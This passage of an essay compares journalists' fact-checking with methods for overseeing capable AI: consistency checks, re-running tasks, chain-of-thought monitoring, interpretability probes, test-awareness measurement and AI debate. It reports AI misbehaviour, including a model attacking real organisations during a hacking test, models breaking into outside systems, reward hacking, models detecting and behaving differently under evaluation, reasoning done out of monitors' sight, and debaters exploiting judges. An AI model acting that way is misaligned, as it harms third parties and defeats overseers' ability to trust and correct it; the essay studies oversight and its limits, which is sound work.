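An overseer can do some version of four things to an AI system that a fact-checker can't do to a senator: ask it the same question a thousand times in identical conditions, erase its memory between answers, read its thoughts, and change its character. None of these requires the overseer to know as much as the system, so they might partly make up for a gap in ability.

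### Contradictions that prove an error

You can tell that some sets of World Cup forecasts contain an error before the tournament is played. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalise this test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose right answers must obey some rule, whatever those answers are. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

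Suppose a model says there is a 40 per cent chance that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. In a separate conversation, it gives an 85 per cent chance that they will hold half or fewer. One of the two must happen, so the forecasts should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 125. If p is the right probability of a female majority, the combined error of the two forecasts is

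|0.40 − p| + |0.85 − (1 − p)| ≥ 0.25,

whatever p is. At least one forecast is therefore off by 12.5 points or more, though the overseer doesn't learn which.

An overseer can question a model again in a separate conversation, where it has no record of its first answer. This matters because a senator who was asked twice would remember the first answer and could make the second one fit.

Fluri and colleagues ran four such checks on two OpenAI models of the time. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the Senate example.

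| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Models sometimes answer differently by chance, so the researchers also asked them the same questions four times. Chance explained less than a fifth of the large violations.

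Both models are long out of date, and neither was a superhuman forecaster. The paper's chess experiments are closer to overseeing superhuman AI, because they test Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board can't change who is winning. Yet in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 such positions, turning or mirroring the board changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to zero. A beginner can see that something has gone wrong without knowing what Black should have played.

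Such failures become rarer as a system improves. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each evaluation, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that targeted inconsistencies found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as picking positions at random did, so overseers of a very capable system would probably need to search this way.

Overseers can also use consistency checks on some decisions that have no agreed correct answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Few lawyers would defend both decisions, even though they may disagree about who deserves bail.

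### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster who answers "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question passes the checks on opposites, rewording and conditional probability, but the forecasts are useless. A model that gives a 90 per cent chance to an event whose true chance is 30 per cent, and 10 per cent to its opposite, also passes the check on opposites. Overseers can therefore use contradictions to prove that a forecaster has made an error, but they can't assume that consistent forecasts are accurate.

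An overseer can learn something about a forecaster's accuracy before any of its forecasts come due by checking whether they are consistent with each other. Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives both American parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays a dollar if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. Forecasters that offered less guaranteed profit also tended to be more accurate once the results were in.

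That correlation may not survive training against the checks. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this by instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its failure rate fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent on opposites but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on reworded questions, so making a model pass one check doesn't necessarily make it more consistent in general.

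A system that set out to deceive would be a harder case. Detectives question suspects separately because liars who can't confer tend to contradict each other. But copies of a model come from the same training, so they may all give the same false answer without conferring.

### Repeating what a system did

An overseer can have an AI repeat a task as well as answer a question again. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run would have shown no such actions about four times in five, and a set of ten runs would have shown none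 about one time in ten.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then rebuilt the incident in simulation, changed the details and asked the model about them. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This method checks whether the model's actions match what it says. Reporters do something similar when they compare a senator's speech with the senator's votes, but they can't stage the vote again.

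Developers can also keep a far more complete record than any politician leaves. After Claude models broke into outside systems during other tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter picked out and found nothing else as serious. Because Claude was reviewing models from its own family, this result is weaker evidence than a search of that size would otherwise provide.

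### Reading what a model computes

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is the closest thing to its thoughts that anyone can simply read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this might not remain possible.

Overseers' ability to monitor a model through its written reasoning seems to be shrinking. A model can't hide its reasoning if it has to write it out to solve a problem, so researchers measure how much it can solve without writing. AISI's tests, as reported in the Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The estimated limit for earlier models was about six minutes.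 OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from similar measurements that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through what they write.

Overseers can examine a model's internal computation as well as its text. As a model processes words, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognise one kind of activity. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes that detect when a model is gaming its reward. But someone has to label the examples, so a probe may miss kinds of misbehaviour that its makers didn't recognise. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried failed to detect the misleading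 answers their training had produced.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without labels. They train two models together. One receives an activation and describes it in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

activation → description → reconstructed activation.

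Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Leaving out something important makes a close reconstruction harder, so the descriptions become more informative. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but didn't say so.

However, this training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true. The second model might reconstruct an activation from words that would mislead a human reader. Both models also start as copies of the model under examination, so they are poor substitutes for the independent expert a reporter would call. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods.

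Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

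Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, doubts that better tools can fully solve the problem, because a model computes with numbers and any translation into language may lose or distort something. Mickens therefore wants safeguards that hold whatever the model is computing, such as rules fixed in advance about which parts of a computer system its output may never influence. These safeguards are a good way to contain a model, but they don't help an overseer decide whether to believe its advice about a drug.

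Some of an overseer's advantage comes from simpler kinds of access, such as seeing the training data or writing the start of a model's reply. In an experiment summarised in the newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, teams looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. A team with only an ordinary customer's access did not find it. Another team, which had both kinds of access, found it without the main interpretability tool. They started a reply with a private-sounding note about what the model should remember not to mention, and the model completed the sentence.

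### Changing the speaker

Developers can try to change a model's character by retraining it. Another issue of the newsletter, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, reports that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour, in varied settings, carries over to new situations better than teaching it only what to do. The overseer still has to find out whether the training changed the model's character or only its behaviour in the cases somebody checked. The Old Bailey prosecutor, for example, kept fabricating even after learning to recognise fabrications almost perfectly.

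Developers can also change a model temporarily by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its activations while it runs, which is called steering. This lets them do a controlled experiment in which the same model answers the same question twice, with one internal difference.

### Whether the system behaves the same when nobody is testing it

The main objection to relying on tests is that they are informative only if the system would behave the same way outside them. Fact-checkers rarely have this problem, because they examine the claim itself. Prasad's count of ten deaths was right or wrong whether or not he expected anyone to check it. An overseer usually wants to predict how a model will behave in millions of conversations that nobody will check, and the prediction fails if the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

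Models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest commercial model from each company did best. Because the researchers asked the models to look for tests, these scores don't measure how often a model considers whether it is being tested without being prompted, or how often it acts on its suspicion.

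In 96 per cent of runs of one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, as 凤凰网 also reports. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents UK AISI's recent findings as signs that oversight is getting harder.

The figure shows that the model said it suspected a test in nearly all runs. If an overseer sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs and counts them all, the rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3 per cent, by the same rule as for a random audit. If only the 40 runs in which the model voiced no suspicion count, the limit rises to 7.5 per cent. Even in some of those 40, the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

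The figure doesn't show that suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better, or that the model could tell this test from real use. A model that always suspected a test, and behaved well whenever it did, would behave well in real use too. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In the hacking incident, the earlier Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation.

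A more direct measure would be how often suspecting a test changes what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The shares for three other recent Claude models were between 32 and 36 per cent. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much, which readers would need to know to correct the results.

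Studies disagree about whether models behave differently when they say they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work linking such statements to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which they had little effect on behaviour. Both could be right, since the studies used different models and tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

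Overseers can weaken a model's internal sense of being tested by steering it, which means adjusting its activations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some staged temptations, so the original test had overstated how well the model behaved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then steered it until it behaved in the test as it did with users. They knew what the difference should be because they had created it. With an ordinary model, an overseer can't be sure that steering has removed all of the model's suspicion, or that it has changed nothing else.

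Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them. It also means that an overseer learns more from a failed test than from a passed one.

More realistic tests help too. The newsletter for May and June reports that replaying conversations from real use measures misbehaviour more accurately. Monitoring real use avoids staging altogether, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or that takes extended reasoning to carry out.

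## Which fact-checking practices still work

Even after an overseer has questioned a system and examined its workings, somebody still has to decide whether a given answer is true. Fact-checkers' methods for deciding this each rely on one or more of four conditions: nobody has trained the speaker on the checker's verdicts, errors come to light, independent experts are available, and the gap in ability between speaker and checker is limited. A method should also work for superhuman AI if developers can arrange the conditions it needs.

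### Leaving the page

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates, and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task they compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. However, the College's site has an official-looking logo and could pass for a neutral medical body's site.

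The researchers gave two points for an accurate, specific description of a site, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one. On the College's site, every fact-checker scored two, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable. Many historians thought both organizations were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

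The students and historians mostly stayed on the site and read it. The fact-checkers read laterally, meaning they soon left the site and opened new tabs to see what others said about its source. One of them left the College's page after eight seconds, looked the group up, and did not return to the article for more than a minute.

This study was small, and the two groups' reputations differed sharply, but it shows how someone can judge a medical source without medical training. The fact-checkers did not have to know more about bullying than the College did, so a wide gap in knowledge hardly mattered. They did need other people to have examined the College independently and written about it.

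Looking up the source is less useful when the source is an AI model. A reader who looks up the College learns to distrust its articles on certain subjects, but looking up a model turns up test scores and complaints, which seldom help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Even if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the overseer still has to work out which answers are wrong.

Teachers have adapted the method by having students look up the claim as well as the source. Education Week (2024) advises students to leave the chatbot and search the wider web for context, and the Digital Inquiry Group's lesson plan *AI Chatbot Claims* has them investigate a chatbot's statements this way. Chatbots can also challenge false claims. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that asked chatbots questions based on false premises,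 such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in checking online information, said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

Searching the web for a claim helps to check it only if the pages found are independent of the AI system that made the claim. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of the web pages that automated programs can collect contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022 and has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. It is 11.6 per cent on the domains most central in the web's network of links and 27.5 per cent on the least central.

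An AI-written page may be accurate, and a person may have written most of an AI-edited one. The danger is that a single mistake gets several apparent confirmations. Suppose an independent page supports a claim 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. Finding support on such a page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. If a share c of pages simply repeat whatever the AI system says, the multiplier falls to

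(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c)).

The multiplier is 2.8 when c is 11.6 per cent and 2.0 when c is 27.5 per cent. This is a worst case, because it counts every page with AI text as a copy of the system under examination. It still suggests that overseers should favour well-connected sites, though with some care. The most central domains include platforms such as WordPress.org and Wix, so a page's place in the network does not guarantee that it is reliable.

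If a superhuman AI reports a discovery, there may be no other source to check it against. Lateral reading would still help with the human sources the AI cites, as it did when FactCheck.org's reporters found Andrew Wakefield's name on a vaccine paper. It can reveal that a journal is disreputable, but somebody still has to read a respectable article to find out whether it supports the claim.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

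A sentence can be partly right, so fact-checkers often break it into separate claims. Suppose an AI model writes, "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at St Mary's Hospital in London, and in 1945 he alone received a Nobel Prize for it." A checker can split this into five claims.

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin | Yes |
| The discovery was in 1928 | Yes |
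| It happened at St Mary's Hospital in London | Yes |
| Fleming received a Nobel Prize for it in 1945 | Yes |
| Nobody shared the prize | No, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain did |

*FActScore* (2023) turned this practice into a widely used measure. It splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. The sentence about Fleming scores four out of five. Under the stricter rule that Jain and colleagues used for their AI checker, one unsupported claim fails the whole sentence. An average is useful for comparing models, but an overseer who has to accept or reject an answer needs something closer to the strict rule.

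SAFE, a 2024 method, has an AI agent search the web for evidence on each fact (*ElementCheck*, 2026). VeriScore, from the same year, tries to extract only verifiable claims. It was still in use in October 2026, when Amatya, Setty and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where the two researchers agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected.

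VeriScore gives true and false claims the same label when it finds no evidence for them, so its results depend heavily on which sources it searches. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. An overseer who mainly fears accepting false claims would rather reject some true ones. But if a superhuman AI made true claims that nobody had published, the method would reject them all.

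Splitting an answer into separate claims makes each judgement easier, which reduces the effect of a gap in reasoning. It doesn't help with a gap in knowledge, because every claim still needs outside evidence.

### When every part is true

If the model deletes the word "alone" from the sentence about Fleming, every remaining claim is true, but a reader could still think that one man deserved all the credit. FActScore measures only whether the stated facts are right, so omissions don't lower the score. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also scores how many of the relevant facts an answer covers. Scoring coverage requires a list of what a good answer should contain, and an overseer may be unable to write one for a question that only a superhuman AI can answer.

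Facts also differ in importance. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), FActScore assumes that every fact has equal weight, that support for a fact is beyond debate, and that the reference source never conflicts with itself. With equal weights, an answer with nine harmless truths about a medicine and one fatal error about the dose would score 90 per cent.

The order of true statements can mislead too. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, who leaves her violent partner, Mike, and later goes out with another man. If a summary mentions the outing before the violence, it suggests that Amy provoked Mike, even though each event happened.

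Zheng and colleagues built a test from 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes. For each summary, an AI model wrote four misleading versions that kept the events but changed their order. The researchers then measured how often a checker scored a correct summary above a misleading one; guessing would give 50 per cent. FActScore got 50.5 per cent. The best checker they tested, a small GPT-4o model that read the whole text at once, got 64.2 per cent. Their own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as each fact. It beat earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 per cent but still missed many misleading summaries.

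Training on claim-by-claim scores can make such problems worse. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a reward whose main part is

S / (1 + T),

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten earns 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true statements that have nothing to do with the question, it earns 18/21, or 0.86, and both false claims are still there.

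When the researchers rewarded accuracy and detail, the trained model's answers won only 36.9 per cent of comparisons with the original model's, partly because they contained true but less relevant statements. Rewarding accuracy and relevance instead raised this to 54.4 per cent and also made the answers more accurate. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with this method and four others, and none of the five improved substantially on the untrained model. They used only a tenth of the published amount of training for this method, so their result does not rule out a larger effect. The relevance term had little influence in their version of the reward, which rose with the number of irrelevant claims. This can't have been the only cause of the irrelevant claims, because about two-fifths of the long answers contained them whichever method was used.

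Claim-by-claim checking works best on answers that nobody has optimized to pass it. Developers who train a model on the resulting score need a separate check of what the claims imply together.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Splitting can also help a judge follow a long argument. In the original form of debate, one AI system breaks its case into parts, the other picks the part it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large program, and the other says that a particular function returns the wrong value. They trace the dispute to a call to an outside library, and then to which version of the library is installed. The human judge looks up the version and doesn't need to understand the rest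 of the program.

This works only if the second system can find the flaw. In 2020 the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often prevent that by making an argument so long and intricate that neither side can tell which step is wrong, even though both know the conclusion is false. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater then divides the numbers between 1 and that number into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which, and no known method can do this for large enough numbers in a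 reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who inspects one step at random will find it sound 999 times out of 1,000. This check therefore rarely distinguishes the flawed argument from a correct one of the same length. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. The judge could check every step, but debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

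In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the first system, the prover, still breaks its case into smaller claims, but the second, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to point to the flaw. The prover then picks a claim and marks the estimator's probability as too high or too low. The two systems repeat the process on that claim, and a human judge settles the last one. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the error, and it gains more when the error is larger.

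The estimator can do well by being honest about its uncertainty. Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

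An honest prover can also lose, because the estimator may express a little doubt about many true claims. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in those probabilities. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, stability requires that

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε,

where a small ρ means a sturdy argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. That conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, which gives ρ = 4. A 1 per cent doubt about each study then allows at most a 4 per cent doubt about the conclusion. In a proof where each of 100 steps is essential, ρ is 100, and the same small doubt about each step could sink the whole proof.

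The guarantee also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every smaller claim that comes up. The human verdict at the end must be correct, so a blind spot in the judge would undermine the method. And training must bring both systems close to their best strategies. The amount of computation the estimator needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its case into only a few claims per round.

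If an honest prover has no stable argument, the judge should reject its case even though the conclusion is true. The protection against dishonest provers does not depend on stability, so the method errs on the side of caution, as FactCheck.org did over the ten children. An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability. The result is theoretical, and developers would still have to find out how many of the arguments they care about are stable.

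### Hearing both sides

Reporters often call someone who disagrees with their first expert. Debate similarly gives an overseer an opposing view, and two experiments have tested whether it helps people who start with mistaken beliefs.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one verdict, which was correct about half the time. Every copy had relevant reference sources to cite.

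| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate led the single adviser by 4.7 points among the sceptics, which could easily be due to chance, and by 15.2 points in the other group. Both groups improved by about seven points from before a debate to after it.

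Much of debate's advantage came from the single adviser's errors. The paper's breakdown implies that participants gave the right verdict in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for it, but in only 37 per cent when the adviser argued against it. Even among participants who started with the right verdict, only 49 per cent kept it after a single adviser argued against it. If people had responded the same way to a better adviser, one that was right 70 per cent of the time would have matched debate. A developer whose adviser is more reliable than that might therefore lose accuracy by adding an opponent, but overseers consider debate because they don't know how reliable the adviser is.

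*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few laypeople know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could explain.

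The improvement was statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is not far above chance on two-option questions. The debate group also started lower than the group with a single adviser, so some of its rise may be a recovery. Combining people's judgements helped. When small groups voted after reading the debate, with more weight given to confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the question after the debate added no measurable improvement.

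Leaving doubtful cases undecided also helped. Among participants who judged alone or in discussion groups, 61.3 per cent of verdicts after a debate were right. Of the 28 per cent of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were right. An overseer who accepted only these verdicts would make fewer mistakes but would leave most questions undecided.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges, though the paper's title suggests that it failed. When the researchers did not tell the judges to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after debate, though the drop could be due to chance. Developers who want to replace the human judge would have to test each model, because a good result for one is little evidence that another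 will do well.

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, reading two reports that argued for opposite verdicts did not make raters more accurate. The AI may have had little useful to add, since it did worse than unaided raters on the sentences in question. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The raters in the study by Jain and colleagues could also search the web, so they didn't depend on the reports for evidence.

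A superhuman debater would know more than the judge, so the null result in fact-checking is weak evidence against debate at that level. But debate works only if the judge can follow the decisive exchange and the opposing system can find the flaw. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may share a mistake that neither raises. Debaters rewarded for winning during training can also learn what sways their judge. Carro and colleagues describe two recent studies of training through debate. In one, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. In the other, it led to less gaming of the reward than standard training with AI feedback.

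### Corrections and reputation

A fact-checking site can publish a correction only after someone finds the mistake. The correction also has to reach people who believed the original, and many of them may never return to the page.

AI developers can do better on the second point. They can replace a model for all its users at once, as OpenAI did within days when an update made ChatGPT flatter people. They can also search stored conversations for other instances of a known mistake. When overseers discover a kind of error they have been missing, developers can recheck old ratings and retrain any reward model that learned from them. These remedies are stronger than a note at the foot of an article, but they still depend on someone finding the errors. Publishing a sample of raters' verdicts, with the evidence behind them, would at least give outsiders a chance to find some.

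Retraining a model is less predictable than correcting an article, because the model may learn only to avoid being caught. Developers can tell whether this has happened only by testing the model on new examples with a checker they kept out of training.

Reputation helps fact-checkers in two ways. It gives them information about a source, as it did with the two groups of paediatricians, and it gives the source a reason to be careful. A speaker who thinks only about consequences has a reason to avoid a false claim when

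gain from the claim < chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

To deter a falsehood that has an even chance of being exposed, the penalty to the speaker must be more than twice the gain, and if the chance is one in a thousand, it must be more than a thousand times the gain. So reputation discourages falsehoods only when someone is likely to discover them and the speaker will still be around and care when that happens. A senator who hopes to be re-elected may meet these conditions, but an AI model has no career in the ordinary sense, and its developers may replace it long before its advice about the next decade turns out to be wrong.

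The company behind the model has a reputation, customers and legal obligations, which give it reasons to test the model and to withdraw it when something goes wrong. Withdrawal protects users even if the model has no stake in the outcome. But a company loses little from errors that nobody recognizes, and those errors matter most with superhuman AI.

Developers can also penalize the model in training for the errors they catch. This affects the model far more reliably than a bad rating affects a senator, but because the checker's verdicts shape the model, it may learn to make errors the checker misses.

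### The practices compared

The table includes three methods from earlier sections: showing evidence without a verdict, keeping some checkers out of training, and testing overseers with planted errors and random audits.

| Practice | What it needs | Does that hold for superhuman AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | Independent people who have examined the source or the claim | Often for human sources the system cites, but not for its own discoveries |
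| Splitting an answer into claims | Evidence for each claim, and no training on the score | Only for claims with outside evidence, and the whole answer can still mislead |
| Showing evidence without a verdict | Evidence that a layperson can follow | For some questions, but fewer as the gap grows |
| Finding the flaw in a long argument | An opponent able to locate it | Not for obfuscated arguments; prover-estimator debate could help if a stable argument exists |
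| Hearing both sides | An opponent that doesn't share the error, and a judge who can follow the dispute | Uncertain, especially if both sides are copies of one model |
| Withholding a verdict | A checker who can tell when the evidence is too weak | Partly, and at the price of rejecting some true answers |
| Keeping some checkers out of training | Developers who leave them out, and checkers with different blind spots | Developers can arrange the first but can't be sure of the second |
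| Planted errors and random audits | Someone who can recognize an error | Yes where a decisive test exists; otherwise only up to the level of the best available experts |
| Publishing corrections | Errors that come to light | Only for errors somebody can detect, though developers can then fix every copy |
| Damage to reputation | Likely exposure, and a speaker with something to lose | Weakly, through the company; retraining and withdrawal replace it for errors that somebody catches |
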